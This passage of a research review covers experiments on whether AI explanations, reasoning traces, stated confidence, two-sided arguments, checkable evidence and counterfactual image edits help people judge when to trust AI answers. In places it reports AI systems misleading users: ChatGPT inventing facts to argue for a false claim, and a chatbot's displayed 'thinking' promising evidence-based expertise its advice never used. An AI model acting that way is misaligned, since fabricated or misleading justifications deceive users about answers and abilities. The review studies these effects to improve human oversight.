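The experiment shows that people trust a flawed trace less than a sound one. Because all 800 workers saw reasoning, it doesn't show whether people trust either kind of trace more than a verdict alone. Asking about errors first may also have made the workers more critical than they would normally be.

### Thinking displays and ratings of the system

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked participants about a chatbot's competence and included a group that saw no thinking. Participants told the chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. One group received only advice. The other two first saw a panel with a "thinking" statement for five seconds, in which the chatbot promised either emotional support or expertise. The model had the same instructions for giving advice in all three groups, but its advice varied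 with the problems people described.

The displayed thinking contained no reasoning about the problem. One participant felt guilty about spending too little time with their parents. According to the displayed thinking, the guidance would be based on evidence and psychological studies. The advice, to set aside regular time each week for calls or visits, was generic and did not draw on any study.

Cox and colleagues report that participants saw the chatbot as trustworthy and competent when its displayed thinking promised expertise, and as warm and caring when it promised emotional support. Without displayed thinking, they described the chatbot as unengaging and felt that it made little effort. Participants tended to credit the chatbot with the particular quality that the text promised, whereas a simple halo effect would have raised all of these impressions together. This pattern suggests that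 a "thinking" panel can raise judgments of competence just by including a claim of competence.

A real trace may not have the same effect. R1's traces are long, repetitive and full of corrections, and they contain no promises to the user. Cox and colleagues studied personal advice, where no answer is plainly wrong, so they could not compare a capable chatbot with a defective one. Testing whether a trace exposes a missing ability would require repeating the colour experiment with a reasoning model, showing some people the trace and others only the answer, and asking both groups what the model cannot do.

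## Explanations that state doubt, give counter-arguments or can be checked

Most of the explanations in these experiments argued for the answers they came with, and readers often found them just as convincing when the answer was wrong. Developers could keep explanations but change them to include the model's confidence, the case against the answer, or something the reader can check.

### How much of a model's doubt reaches the reader

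A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers. These often indicate fairly well whether the chosen answer is right, but users normally don't see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge the answers from the model's text alone.

For multiple-choice exam questions, they used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and measured the model's confidence as the probability of its chosen option relative to the other three. For trivia questions, they used GPT-4o mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, asked it whether its own short answer was true, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. They picked questions from across the range of model confidence, which made the sets harder than usual, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right.

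Each of 301 people saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. In Experiment 1, 122 of them read default explanations, which the researchers got by simply asking the model to explain its answer.

Steyvers and colleagues compared people with models on two measures. Expected calibration error is the average distance between confidence and actual accuracy:

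$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average confidence}_m - \text{share correct}_m\bigr|$$

The N estimates go into bins by size, with n_m in bin m. If half of all estimates fall into a bin where people average 90 per cent confidence but 60 per cent of the answers are right, that bin adds 0.15 to the error. The other measure, AUC, measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

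The calibration gap is people's calibration error minus the model's, and the discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus people's. The table also includes results from Experiment 2 for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
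| Calibration error, people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, the calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and only 0.02 for GPT-4o. The discrimination gaps were 0.16, 0.14 and 0.19, respectively. People who read GPT-4o's explanations were therefore nearly as well calibrated as the model, but they were still poor at telling which of its answers were wrong. On the signal detection measure used earlier, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d' of about 0.3, and an AUC of 0.75 to a d' of nearly 1.

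No group saw the answers alone, so the experiment cannot show that default explanations caused either gap. People who know little physics might judge answers to physics questions just as badly without explanations.

### Longer explanations and stated doubt

Experiment 2, with another 179 people, included the closest thing to an answer-only presentation. The researchers prompted the model to say that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, whatever its actual confidence. They also varied the length of the explanation, which was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or left out. When it was left out, people read only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

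People were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. Short explanations also made them more confident than the bare statement did, and long explanations made them more confident still. But long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. This fits the persuasion hypothesis better than the exposure hypothesis, although the design left little room for discrimination to improve. The stated certainty was unrelated to whether the answer was right, so relying on it could not help people judge correctness.

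The matched wording in the table removes that problem, but no participant received a set of matched explanations. Steyvers and colleagues simulated one by keeping only the responses where the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" responses when the model's confidence was at most 0.65 and "sure" responses when it was above 0.75. They chose these thresholds to give good results on the same data, which overstates the benefit. The chosen thresholds raised the AUC for GPT-3.5's readers from 0.589 to 0.694. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUC was 0.649, which is a little over half of that improvement. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models reworded their default explanations, gave similar results after the same kind of selection.

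Matched wording helped people judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know which of the other three options to pick. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions.

A statement of doubt also doesn't identify a missing ability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models put uncertainty into words, argues that they should also explain why they are uncertain. Such explanations would be more useful for finding a defect if the reasons were genuine. In Experiment 2, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then share the same velocity. When the prompt told it to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might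 be moving in different directions. A reader could easily conclude that GPT-3.5 does not understand collisions, but its default explanation described this one correctly.

*PaperTrail* (2026) summarises experiments in which marking uncertain words or withholding direct answers made people rely less on wrong answers. However, these measures often slowed users down and did not reliably improve the balance between trusting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

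### Arguments for and against a claim

A counter-argument gives readers a specific reason to doubt an answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, judged whether claims were true. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims, which were meant to be hard to check, and half were false.

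One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict with its explanation, and a fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The last group saw a "contrastive" explanation, which showed ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim side by side.

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78 per cent of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for claims where ChatGPT was right and claims where it was wrong. H is the rate at which people agreed with its right verdicts, and F is the rate at which they agreed with its wrong ones. Because each claim is either true or false, H − F can be calculated from these accuracy figures.

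| What people saw | Accuracy, verdict right | Accuracy, verdict wrong | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.10 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.33 |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.22 |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.30 |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.29 |

Explanations raised overall accuracy from 59 to 74 per cent, about as much as the paragraphs did, and people needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But accepting every verdict without reading further would have given 78 per cent accuracy. Nobody was shown the verdict alone, so the improvement may have come entirely from the verdicts and not from the explanations.

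People shown arguments on both sides were much better at judging claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, but worse at judging those it had got right. Palod and colleagues later also found that people accepted wrong answers least often when given two-sided explanations. At the rates in the table, the ordinary explanation leads to more correct judgments than the two-sided one whenever the model is right more than 60 per cent of the time. People who saw both arguments did not see ChatGPT's verdict, however, so some of the difference may come from hiding the verdict rather than from the counter-argument.

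People often sided with whichever argument seemed stronger. This worked when ChatGPT argued a false position badly. For example, it disputed the true claim that one spacecraft has visited Neptune and the planet has more than 13 moons by objecting that Neptune has 14, which supports the claim. Sometimes it agreed with the other side, which was an even clearer hint. At other times it made up facts. To support a false claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for wins, it stated that he does, while the opposing argument gave his correct rank, fifth. Readers couldn't tell from the two texts which rank was correct. This method will become less useful if newer models argue for false claims more skilfully, but whether they do can't be determined from results for GPT-3.5.

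In a later claim-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants reported using explanations somewhat more when the AI was right (55.5 per cent) than when it was wrong (48.1 per cent). Some participants spotted errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence. Reactions to explanations of the system's uncertainty were mixed.

### Whether the explanation makes checking easier

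Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Describing how the AI reached the answer is not enough, because sound-looking reasoning can lead to a wrong answer and bad reasoning to a right one. Even someone who correctly rejects the reasoning still has to solve the problem.

One of their examples asks where Albert Einstein was born. The system answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, which is all the reader needs to check the answer. In another, the system calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects and the theme, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible. The highlights cannot show this, so the reader has to read the whole review. For a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, even reading the whole file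 would not be enough, because the outcome lies in the future.

Fok and Weld sorted earlier results on 29 tasks by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They asked whether people working with the AI had done better than either did alone.

| Does the explanation allow verification? | Tasks | Better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 0 clearly, 3 doubtful |

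The doubtful cases include both of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, where people did as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores as they did when explanations were added.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the outcomes had been published. They classified Bansal and colleagues' explanations of LSAT questions as not allowing it. In the later paper *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations by a language model raised people's accuracy on questions from the same test well above the AI's own. These explanations may have been easier to check, but testing the theory requires a measure of checkability that doesn't depend on the result.

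The account fits the colour experiment, where participants could check the answers against the picture and explanations hardly changed which answers they accepted. But Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions, so it doesn't cover the higher ratings of the systems' abilities. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do, but a checkable explanation needn't do this. For example, users can tell from the sentence about Ulm where Einstein was born, but not which questions the system gets wrong.

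They also object to treating every accepted wrong answer as a lapse in judgment. Suppose two people with identical records apply for loans, the AI gives the same advice about both, and only one repays. A loan officer who follows the advice both times will be wrong once, even if both decisions were sensible. The same objection applies to F, because a high value can mean either that users were careless or that nobody could have told right advice from wrong.

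### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly varied how much effort it took to check an answer. They argue that people weigh this effort against the risk of being wrong, so an explanation will reduce the acceptance of wrong answers if it makes checking much easier. The study is one of the five successes Fok and Weld list, so it is not independent support for their argument.

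The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw only its answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In easy mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In 50 by 50 mazes, people accepted wrong answers less often with the route. The estimate for 25 by 25 mazes also suggested a reduction, but was too uncertain to establish one.

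The form of the explanation also mattered. Other participants got the same route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this accepted a wrong answer, but the group had only 15 people. In a separate study, raising the payment for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced the acceptance of wrong answers.

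The written directions contained everything needed to find the mistake, but this didn't help people. Many generated explanations have the same problem. To check one of Palod and colleagues' exam solutions, a reader would have had to work through the mathematics line by line, and checking a long reasoning trace takes even more work.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because the researchers made sure every wrong answer came with a visible error. Language models often give wrong answers with no such sign. The errors were also specific. Someone who sees a route pass through a wall learns that the exit is wrong and that the system ignores walls, which is the kind of discovery the exposure hypothesis predicts. But Vasconcelos and colleagues did not ask what participants thought the system was bad at, and they withheld feedback during the main task so that people's opinion of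 the AI's ability would stay the same.

### Changing the picture instead of giving a reason

A written explanation is a claim about why the system gave its answer. Users can test some of these claims by changing the picture and asking again. The altered picture and its new answer form a counterfactual example. Because the new answer is the system's actual output, it can't be unfaithful in the way a generated explanation can.

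The team that tested attention maps in 2020 tried this a year later. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a tennis match with the question "What sport is being played?" The team's system answered "tennis". When they erased the racket, it answered "baseball", although the sport had not changed. It also answered "baseball" for a real photograph of a baseball game, which does not reveal the problem.

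Online workers saw a picture with the system's answer, and some also saw two further examples. They then predicted whether the system would answer the same question correctly for a new photograph. The edited pictures had one high-attention region and one low-attention region erased. Attention came either from people's markings of the relevant regions or from the system's own attention values.

| Examples shown | Correct predictions, system right | Correct predictions, system wrong | Average of the two |
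|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| Random pictures and questions | 78.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Edits guided by people's attention | 73.1% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Edits guided by the system's attention | 77.2% | 42.8% | 60.0% |
| Other real photographs, same question | 85.9% | 43.8% | 64.9% |

Alipour and colleagues conclude that counterfactual examples work better than random ones. Edits guided by people's attention had an advantage of only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance even if every prediction were independent (p ≈ 0.08). Real photographs had the highest average, but they helped people predict only the system's successes. The group that saw them also had a different mix of test cases, with the system wrong in 36 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent for the other groups.

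The column for wrong answers matters most for finding defects. Only examples with edits guided by people's attention clearly helped workers predict those answers. Part of the improvement came from a general increase in suspicion, because these workers also predicted fewer of the system's successes than those who saw random examples.

No group read a reason in words, so the study can't show whether altered pictures expose a defect better than sentences do. In the colour experiment, altered pictures could plausibly have worked better. If participants had seen the photograph of the green trees again with the leaves recoloured orange, and the system had still called them green, it would have been hard to believe that the system saw colour well. The sentence "because the trees are green" beside a picture of green trees looked like evidence that it did.

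But someone has to think of the right alteration, such as recolouring the leaves, which is easy if they already suspect the defect and much harder if they don't. Erasing part of the picture, as Alipour and colleagues did, would probably not have revealed colour blindness. Their fully automatic edits, guided by the system's own attention, were only slightly better than showing no examples and did not help users predict failures.

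### Systems that report where they fail

The most direct remedy would be for a system to tell users what it is bad at. Experiments on this seem to be rare. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested something close to it in *Beyond Predictions*. They used a model that predicted from census data whether people in California earned more than $80,000, and was right 80 per cent of the time. They then trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the first would go wrong. The tree sorted cases into groups of similar people, and the first model was more accurate for some groups than for others.

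In the experiment, 272 participants each judged 40 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. Some worked without the AI. The rest saw its predictions, either alone or with one of three additions: a statement that the AI was 80 per cent accurate overall, that statement plus its accuracy for "similar individuals", or its confidence in each prediction.

Behzad and colleagues report that any information about the AI's performance improved people's decisions. Both the confidence scores and the accuracy for similar cases helped people tell when to trust a prediction, and the accuracy figures seemed to help slightly more. For four of the eight wrong predictions, the researchers chose cases where these figures were misleadingly high, so even a participant who read them perfectly would have got a warning about only half of the errors.

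However, the participants never learned what the model's weaknesses were. The researchers considered showing them the tree, or the branch that applied to each case, but decided that it would be too much information. Participants saw how accurate the model was for similar individuals, but not what made those individuals similar. That percentage can give a user reason to doubt a particular prediction. To anticipate the next failure without being warned, the user would need a description of the weakness, such as "this model often misjudges people who work part-time" (an invented example). The experiment did not test descriptions like this.
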